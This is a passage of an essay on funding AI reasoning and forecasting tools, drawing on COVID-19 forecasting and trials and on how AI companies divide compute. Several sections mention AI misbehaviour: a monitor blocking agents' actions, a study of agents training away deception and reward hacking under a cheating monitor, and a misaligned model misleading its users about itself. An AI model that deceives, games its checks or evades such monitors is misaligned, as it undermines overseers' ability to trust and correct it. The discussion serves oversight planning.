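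IHME's model reportedly influenced White House strategy while epidemiologists were criticising it as too optimistic. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, said on 29 March that IHME's estimates were similar to her own. According to *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, her outlook supported the administration's wish to relax restrictions. The model may therefore have had influence partly because the administration welcomed its forecasts. IHME also forecast the total for the whole wave, which officials wanted to know, while the Hub's combined forecast covered only the next four weeks.

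Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths from late April 2020 to October 2021. They compared each model with a baseline that repeats last week's number and adds a margin of error. A score below 1 means less error than the baseline. The table shows a few of the 28 models they scored. The IHME entry is a later, heavily revised version of the institute's model.

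| Model | Error relative to the baseline | How often deaths fell within its 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model (University of Massachusetts) | 0.63 | 93% |
| Second-best single model (Dean Karlen, a physicist) | 0.64 | 86% |
| IHME | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA | 1.37 | 31% |

The Hub's combined forecast was the most accurate overall, but only by a small margin. Karlen built a model that came close without needing a decade of influenza forecasting. The Hub still had an advantage because nobody in April 2020 could have known which single model to trust, and its combined forecast was the only one that ranked in the top half of the models more than three-quarters of the time. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* found that combined projections also fitted the data better than single models in England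 in late 2021 and 2022.

Forecasts of new cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. When the winter, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the 95% ranges contained the actual number less than half of the time. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow reported cases by weeks, and modellers had no similar early signal for cases. Even for deaths, the combined forecast tended to be too low when numbers were rising and too high when they were falling.

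Preparation therefore produced a more reliable forecast, but it was least reliable when officials most needed it. It also came a month late. That delay was short compared with the whole pandemic, but it covered the weeks when the White House was choosing its early strategy.

### Vaccines

80,000 Hours uses the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 as its example of lag because they arrived about 15 years after the technology had been shown to work. Researchers did a lot of necessary work in those years. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of RNA's building blocks stopped it from setting off a strong immune reaction. A vaccine also needed a way to carry the RNA into cells, and regulators approved the first drug to use a similar carrier, tiny bubbles of fat, only in 2018. In 2017 researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, published a way to hold the virus's spike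 protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise.

If we measure the lag from when all the parts existed, it was closer to three years than 15, and for most of that time nobody knew which virus to vaccinate against. So the example is better evidence that work done early can last until it is needed (premise 4) than that the default lag is long.

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and within days Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had chosen a vaccine design. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The large final trials began on 27 July, Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first results on 9 November, and Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December, about 11 months after the genome appeared.

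Companies saved time on Covid-19 vaccines by overlapping stages of testing, and governments by paying for doses before anyone knew that the vaccines worked. But the final trials had to wait for enough participants to catch the disease. Pfizer's main analysis used 170 cases among more than 40,000 people. Hiring more scientists would not have made those cases come sooner, though the growing epidemic did. Similarly, outcomes that can be used to score forecasts might arrive faster in an AI crisis than in quiet years.

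Early work did not guarantee success. The German company CureVac had specialised in mRNA since 2000, before Moderna or BioNTech existed, but its first COVID-19 vaccine was only 48% effective. That vaccine did not use the altered building block found in the successful ones. Histories that mention only Moderna and BioNTech make preparation look more reliable than it was.

### Plans for the wrong disease

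Britain had an elaborate pandemic plan, but it was written in 2011 for influenza, on the assumption that trying to stop a new influenza virus from spreading would waste resources. Officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016 but did not rewrite the plan. COVID-19 generally takes longer than influenza to cause symptoms, which gives officials more time to trace and isolate contacts. South Korea used that time to do so, while Britain abandoned community contact tracing in March 2020. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

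General measures of preparedness also predicted Covid-19 outcomes poorly. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their ability to handle outbreaks, ranked the United States first and Britain second out of 195. By the end of 2020 both had some of the highest reported death rates among large rich countries. A study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found no meaningful link between such scores and infection rates, but it did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and each other.

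Later work partly supported the Index. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores did have fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for population age and unreported deaths. The United States remained an exception. Capacity may have helped on average, but having it did not ensure that leaders used it.

Some improvised systems also worked well. Lauren Gardner and her student Ensheng Dong at Johns Hopkins University put a dashboard of COVID-19 cases online in January 2020. The Forecast Hub later scored forecasts against Johns Hopkins data, so the prepared system depended on an improvised one. California's health department launched CalCAT, a website that collects models for local officials, in June 2020. It has since expanded to cover influenza, and its team attributes its survival to partnerships with the people who supply the models, according to *Keeping a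 modeling-driven public health dashboard relevant*.

Improvised judgement did fairly well too. Between February and May 2020, when few computer models were available, researchers surveyed 41 experts in infectious disease modelling 13 times. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the experts' estimates of American deaths in 2020 were too low, but the actual number fell within all five of their 90% ranges. Those ranges were often very wide, which reflected the experts' uncertainty but made them less useful for planning. The people improvising had also worked on epidemic forecasting for years, and one of the researchers was Nicholas Reich, whose laboratory ran the Forecast Hub.

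### What people could reuse

The most reusable preparations were general. Researchers could reuse a simple trial design from ISIS-2, which studied heart attacks, and a weekly forecasting routine from the influenza contests. Assumptions about a particular disease were much less reusable. IHME's first model relied partly on the shape of the epidemic in Wuhan, where the lockdown was far stricter than any in the United States. The Forecast Hub's team replaced even the old data format, but it kept the practice of submitting forecasts in advance and scoring them publicly, along with the people who already knew how to do it.

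Legal powers created after one outbreak could also be used in the next. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved the first company's COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. In the United States, the CDC's own test was faulty, and until 29 February the FDA required other qualified laboratories to wait for its review before using tests they had developed.

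Trust between researchers and officials may have mattered as much as any of this. In Austin, Texas, a university team worked with the city on a model that tracked hospital admissions, and officials used it to decide when to open and close extra care sites. Reich and Ray (2022) argue in *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response* that researchers and governments have to build such relationships in "peace time". They direct the Forecast Hub, so they have an interest in steady funding, but other evidence supports their view. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* reports that, in a study of 143 people in 46 countries, a forecast's credibility depended on trust and working relationships as well as statistical quality.

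*Data generation and modeling during COVID-19* (Nixon, Truelove and Gardner, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 112 Americans who had worked on the COVID-19 response. More than half of those who used data and models said that working with researchers had directly affected their decisions, but only a third of the researchers who worked with officials heard whether and how their work had been useful. The respondents were volunteers from professional mailing lists, who probably thought better of models than the average official did. Their most serious complaint was about data, followed by a shortage of staff. States defined cases and deaths differently, and researchers spent much of their time making the numbers comparable.

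### How far this applies to AI

A pandemic resembles a fast takeoff mainly in that both are new and force people to act quickly. RECOVERY's investigators needed 99 days to go from a first draft to the dexamethasone result. The pandemic lasted more than two years, so most of the patients who could benefit had not yet fallen ill by then. If decisions are spread evenly, as in the earlier model of the lag, support that arrives after 99 days can inform about 73% of decisions in a 12-month period but only 46% in a six-month one. REMAP-CAP's ten-day head start would add about five percentage points in the six-month period. By this measure, a team that can improvise as RECOVERY did would be too slow only in the fastest takeoffs. Few institutions have that ability, as the thousands of uninformative trial arms show.

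Novelty affects forecasts in a similar way in both cases. The Hub's combined forecast was too low while deaths were rising, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Forecasters could prepare by widening their ranges when growth is rapid and by looking for an early signal, as case numbers were for deaths. Minor misbehaviour by AI agents might be such a signal, since the behaviour behind the July attack began well before the attack. But a company would have to record such incidents consistently for some time before anyone could tell how well they predict serious ones.

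However, the COVID-19 comparisons favor tools whose results people can count. Researchers could judge those tools within weeks from deaths and infections, but nobody can score advice about a treaty that way. The closest thing to a strategic tool was the Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020 and combined several teams' projections of what would happen under different assumptions, for example about vaccination. It informed the US government's vaccine advisory committee, and users praised it in the survey by Nixon and colleagues. Their praise is stronger evidence that people wanted the tool than that it improved decisions.

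The critical period would itself bring a large supply of skilled AI labour. The pandemic also brought extra labour, on a smaller scale, as researchers dropped other work to help. The number of models that forecast deaths for the Hub rose from four in its first weeks to about 41 a week in 2021. The Hub's common format made this extra work useful, whereas the drug trials had thousands of willing researchers but wasted most of their work because they lacked a common protocol. AI labour might be easier to organise, because one institution could give the same instructions to thousands of copies of a model. In that case, improvising would work better than it did in 2020.

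But some of the shortages of 2020 would remain. Hospitals had little time for research, so RECOVERY's investigators asked very little of them. Officials in a crisis will have little attention to spare for AI tools, however many there are. AI could take over the tedious work of making data comparable, but it cannot recover incidents that a company never recorded. Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident would take little effort and, compared with the years that REMAP-CAP took, little time. The United States and China had not yet done this when they announced their channel.

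The other difference is that the same technology produces both the reasoning tools and the danger. A more infectious virus does not make doctors better at running trials, but a more capable AI model could be both a better adviser and a more dangerous agent. This is a reason to wait, since a tool improvised in 2028 could run on a far better model than one finished in 2026. But the shared technology also creates a risk that the pandemic did not have, because a misaligned model might give misleading advice about itself.

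By 31 March 2020, when the RECOVERY trial had only 151 patients, a committee of outside experts had met to monitor its data. The trial's investigators had a different danger in mind, but an institution that relies on an AI adviser could guard against bad evidence in a similar way. It could appoint outside experts in advance, with access to its records and the authority to tell it to stop using the adviser. They would need to know the subject well enough to check the advice without using the same model, and to keep that knowledge while everyone else came to depend on the tool.

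Measures against the danger could also make the tools unavailable. Lockdowns did not close the hospitals where RECOVERY was running, but the export controls of June 2026 took Fable 5 offline. Any reasoning tool that ran only on Fable 5 would have stopped working, perhaps just as officials wanted advice about the ban. A model's refusals can cause the same problem, as Hugging Face's staff found in July. An institution can prepare by testing its tool on models from several companies and keeping a copy of an open model on its own computers. The open model would probably be weaker, but staff could practise with it and learn its faults before they had to rely on it.

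## Who gets the AI labour and compute once AI research is automated?

An institution can keep an open model on its own computers, but the strongest models run on chips that a few companies control. Once AI systems do most AI research, those companies will decide how much AI labour goes to each kind of work. Premise 5, that waiting for stronger AI would not be better, depends partly on how they divide it. A funder who waits for abundant AI labour gains nothing if none of it goes to epistemic tools.

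### Why compute becomes the main input

Compute (computing power) already limits AI research, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a company that doubles its compute but keeps the same researchers speeds up progress by about 37%, and one that doubles both doubles the rate of progress.

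Automated research changes this because compute then supplies the labour too. If the amount of AI labour is proportional to the chips that run it, doubling the company's compute doubles both inputs, so progress doubles without new hires. Under the formula, progress is fastest when the company uses 55% of its research chips to run AI workers and 45% for their experiments, which include training new models. The exponents are rough estimates, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on their exact values.

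More AI labour also makes each chip more valuable. With ten times as much labour and the same compute for experiments, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast, and an extra chip would add about 3.5 times as much progress as before. Greenblatt, whose Redwood Research post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is the source of the formula, guesses that making researchers five times as fast would only double the pace of AI progress. So anyone who wants chips for another purpose will be asking for them when they are most useful for building the next model.

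Once AI research is automated, whoever controls the chips will largely decide which tools improve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third, but their own AI laboratories got much less, partly because Google rents chips to customers. A government or charity can therefore still rent chips, but it can't rent a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

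### Five uses for the same chips

A company with a spare chip could use it to build its next model, serve paying customers, improve security, do alignment research or develop AI tools for better reasoning. Building the next model and serving customers have the clearest returns. The leading companies are only months apart, and demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to a May 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

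Security needs more chips as the number of agents grows. Anthropic screens every action its research agents propose before they carry it out, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In August 2026 the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A company can't cut this screening much without running fewer agents, and after the break-ins of 2026 its security staff can point to real damage when they ask for compute.

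In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%, according to Soni, Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives 12% as the share of all research compute that AI-driven work used, whether or not that work was on safety. If the first reading, which has more support, is right, AI-run research at Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to safety than the company's AI research does overall, which is mildly encouraging.

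The 6% may understate Anthropic's effort, because the company counted compute as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Raj reports that the company also cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without using many chips. Infobae's examples of safety work are alignment, interpretability (studying how a model works inside) and evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 6% went to reasoning tools.

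Giving a small share of compute to epistemic tools would barely slow the next model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute. Their example is a company that uses 66% of it for capabilities research. If that company moved one percentage point to epistemic tools, and progress depended only on compute, its capabilities research would slow by about 1.5%, or five and a half days a year. But other people could make the same argument for their own projects. Ten projects that each took one point would slow the research by 15%, or almost two months a year, which is much of a typical lead over a rival.

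### What the automated alignment researchers achieved

Advocates of alignment research now have evidence of what it can do with a little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults, such as sycophancy and deception, in small open models. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would read what others had tried, propose a training method, submit its code to a monitor that looked for cheating, and train the model for about half an hour on one chip.

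The researchers ran each method on three to five tests per fault and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, instead of the 50% a simple average would give. Agents therefore had to improve on every test to score well. The best methods also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. Most of the gains carried over to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not generalise.

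Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a full search cost at most $960, plus about 80 hours of training on one chip. For comparison, the researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety $150 an hour for up to eight hours to develop an idea, or as much as $1,200 per idea. On all seven faults that people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because they could keep the best of about 150 attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

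In a test closer to what a company would do in an automated takeoff, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, this training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score covers only the same ten faults, and Anthropic published the study, so it had an interest in a good result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents outperformed people on a well-defined alignment problem.

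The agents made the least progress on faults that matter a great deal in a reasoning tool. They closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 39% for hiding uncertainty and 40% for making claims that a source does not support. They did better on deception (82%), which also matters in an adviser, and on reward hacking (96%), which means exploiting a loophole in a goal. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the tests and models differed between faults. Still, on this evidence, more AI labour would not quickly produce an adviser that disagrees with its user when it should.

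### What epistemic tools could show

Someone who wanted chips for a forecasting tool could copy this study by having agents try out forecasting methods and reporting how much accuracy improved for each $1,000 spent. But Chen's agents could score each method soon after training it, while a forecast about next quarter takes a quarter to check. Trying 150 methods one after another, with a three-month wait for each result, would take more than 37 years. Trying them all at once would take three months, but the agents couldn't use what they learned from one attempt to improve the next. Testing on past events would avoid the wait, but the answers can leak.

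Forecasting tools might also get some of the chips set aside for alignment. Chen and colleagues suggest training one model to predict which new faults the next AI system will develop, and another to predict whether an experiment will work. The second could save more compute than it uses. If one in ten long experiments succeeds, and a forecaster lets researchers skip half of the failures without losing any successes, they would need 5.5 experiments for each success instead of ten. A company would also want that tool for capabilities research, which would make it easier to fund but might bring on the dangerous phase sooner.

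The case for using chips on strategy advice is much weaker, because nobody can give a company a score that improves with each extra chip. Most of the benefits would also go to other people. If better advice led to a sound treaty, the company that paid for the chips would gain no more than its rivals.

| Use of an extra chip | What it buys | When people can tell | Main weakness of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
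| Next model | Capability, compared with rivals | Weeks or months | Can add to the danger |
| Paying customers | Revenue | Immediately | Customers choose what the labour does |
| Security | Fewer break-ins and thefts | In tests, or after an incident | Attacks that fail attract little notice |
| Alignment research | Fewer faults, for about $1,000 a search | Hours or days | Works on faults that have a test |
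| Epistemic tools | Better forecasts, and perhaps better decisions | Months for forecasts, sometimes never for decisions | Most of the benefit goes to outsiders |

A manager comparing these rows during a race would probably rank epistemic tools last, even if they were worth more to the world than an extra day's progress on the next model.

### One percent of the agents

Premise 5 is weakest for work that plentiful AI labour could do quickly. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. One percent of them, or 300 agents, running day and night would work about 2.6 million hours a year, which is about 1,300 working years of 2,000 hours. At Chen's figure of $4 an hour, they would cost about $10.5 million a year.

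Ten people building a reasoning tool today would work 20,000 hours in a year, which costs $3 million at $150 an hour. The 300 agents would work the same number of hours in less than three days, for $80,000. If agents were only a tenth as productive per hour as people, the job would take them four weeks and cost $800,000. A funder who waited could save most of the money and get a tool built on a better model.

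However, the 1,300 working years are not equivalent to 1,300 years of a research institute's work, because somebody has to decide what the agents should build and check that it is good. Even one minute of checking for each hour of an agent's work would take 43,800 hours a year, or 22 people working full-time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Monitoring the agents' behaviour takes less human time, because AI does nearly all of it. Raj reports that Anthropic's system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 to people. But monitoring for misbehaviour does not show whether a forecasting tool gives good advice.

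The agents would also need ways to tell whether their work had improved the tool. In a year, 300 agents could run almost 11,000 searches as large as one of Chen's. Her study needed several carefully checked tests for each of ten faults, and nobody has close to 11,000 good tests of judgement. Without more good tests, the agents would mostly find better ways to score well on the few that exist. They could help write more, but people would still have to decide whether the new tests measured good judgement.

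They would also need chips for experiments. Chen's agents used about one hour of training for every three hours of their own work, so 300 agents working the same way would use about 100 more chips, not counting those that scored the results. An allocation measured only in agents could leave them unable to test their ideas.

The agents also could not speed up building a track record or earning a ministry's trust, so waiting for the agents makes sense only for the software.

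The calculation also assumes that somebody grants the 1%. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists a lack of compute, money or staff among the ways automated alignment research could fail. He calls such practical failures extremely serious and says he has no fancy response to them. Epistemic tools have far fewer advocates inside the leading AI companies than alignment research, which has some at every one of them.

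### What became of earlier promises

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the team's work over the next four years. The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, so OpenAI was promising compute for automated safety research before AI could do it.

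Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never received close to the promised 20%. One source said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The sources were anonymous and, having lost a dispute over the budget, were not neutral, but OpenAI published no figures at the time that could have settled the question.

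In August 2024 Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. That was a much easier promise to keep, because a company can count many things it already does as safety, including filters on its paid products.

Governments have changed their minds too. In August 2024 Britain's new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, saying the money had never been set aside. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for one of them, a supercomputer in Edinburgh. A California law passed in September 2025 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but left the funding to build it to later budgets.

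The most specific commitment of 2025 was the Alignment Project, a small fund of £15 million for outside researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits alongside it. At an assumed price of $4 an hour for one chip, the full credits would run about 190 chips for a year, which is enough for many experiments like Chen's but not for training a leading model.

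In 2026 Anthropic disclosed how it divided its compute, but did not promise a share. Raj reports that Anthropic plans to keep publishing the figures and to let outside evaluators monitor them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the numbers would probably shift if companies coordinated on slowing down. Regular publication would at least let outsiders notice if the 6% fell. For now they have only weaker evidence, such as *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis of what companies publish, which found that the safety share of Anthropic's output had been falling. But it counted every publication equally, so the share may have fallen only because product teams are publishing more.

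Other money could be used to buy compute later. Mowshowitz mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The White House accord of September 2026, as the Associated Press described it, did not mention a share of compute. None of these commitments reserves anything for epistemic tools.

On this record, a 10% chance that a company will give them 1% of its agents seems reasonable, and may be too high. That would reduce the expected value of waiting from 1,300 working years of labour a year to about 130. Anyone who could raise the chance from 10% to 20% would add another 130 expected working years a year, before any correction for quality. Few people could add that much by writing software themselves.

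### Securing a share beforehand

Forethought wants advocates to win over the people who control compute before AI research is automated. In its 2026 article, Forethought adds that these people would need good taste in choosing and designing tools. A manager who has never seen a useful reasoning tool may agree to fund one but pick a poor one.

The main argument against an early start is that compute used early achieves less. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, a chip-hour used in late 2026 does a third as much as one used in late 2027, and a ninth as much as one used in late 2028. People who use a lot of compute now would get a weaker tool and have less left for the period when it matters.

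But a company can promise some of its 2028 compute without using any in 2026. The early spending would go on demonstrations, which are cheap if they cost about as much as Chen's searches. A hundred searches at about $1,000 each would cost roughly 1% as much as running the 300 agents for a year. To persuade a manager, a demonstration should improve a judgement the company already has to make, such as whether a model is likely to exceed its authority in the next month.

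Staff inside a company can help by knowing which managers allocate chips and asking them for some while they are deciding. But sympathetic employees are not enough, since OpenAI's Superalignment team had senior leaders and a public promise of compute and still ran short. Staff may have more influence if their tool also saves other teams compute, as one that forecasts experiment results might.

Promises made beforehand are also most likely to fail during a close race, when each chip adds the most to the next model. Outside checks would make it harder for companies to break these promises secretly, but small shares of compute are difficult to check. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error in a company's compute accounts to about 6%, even if the company tried to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of its total compute, an auditor could not tell from those accounts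 whether the company had kept a promise to give tool-builders 1%. The auditor would have to check a separate record of the chips the tool-builders had used.

An industry-wide limit on capabilities research might free more compute than any pledge. In Dean and Larsen's example, the limit cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Epistemic tools would compete with security and alignment research for the remaining 29%. Whether a tool could use that compute would depend on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Under such a rule, a narrow fact-checker might be exempt, but training a strong general forecaster probably would not be.

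Funders can pay for some tools themselves instead of relying on AI companies to donate labour or compute. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, a large foundation could hire 300 agents for a year. These agents could build tools for ministries, journalists and the public, using models anyone can buy. The price could rise sharply if demand keeps outgrowing supply, so funders who plan to wait should consider reserving capacity in advance.

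Supporters would need an agreement with an AI company to build a tool that reads its incident records or runs on a model it has not released. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that the agreement should specify the chip-hours for each quarter, who may spend them, and which models the agents will use. If it does not specify the models, the company could keep its promise by providing 300 copies of one that its own researchers had stopped using.
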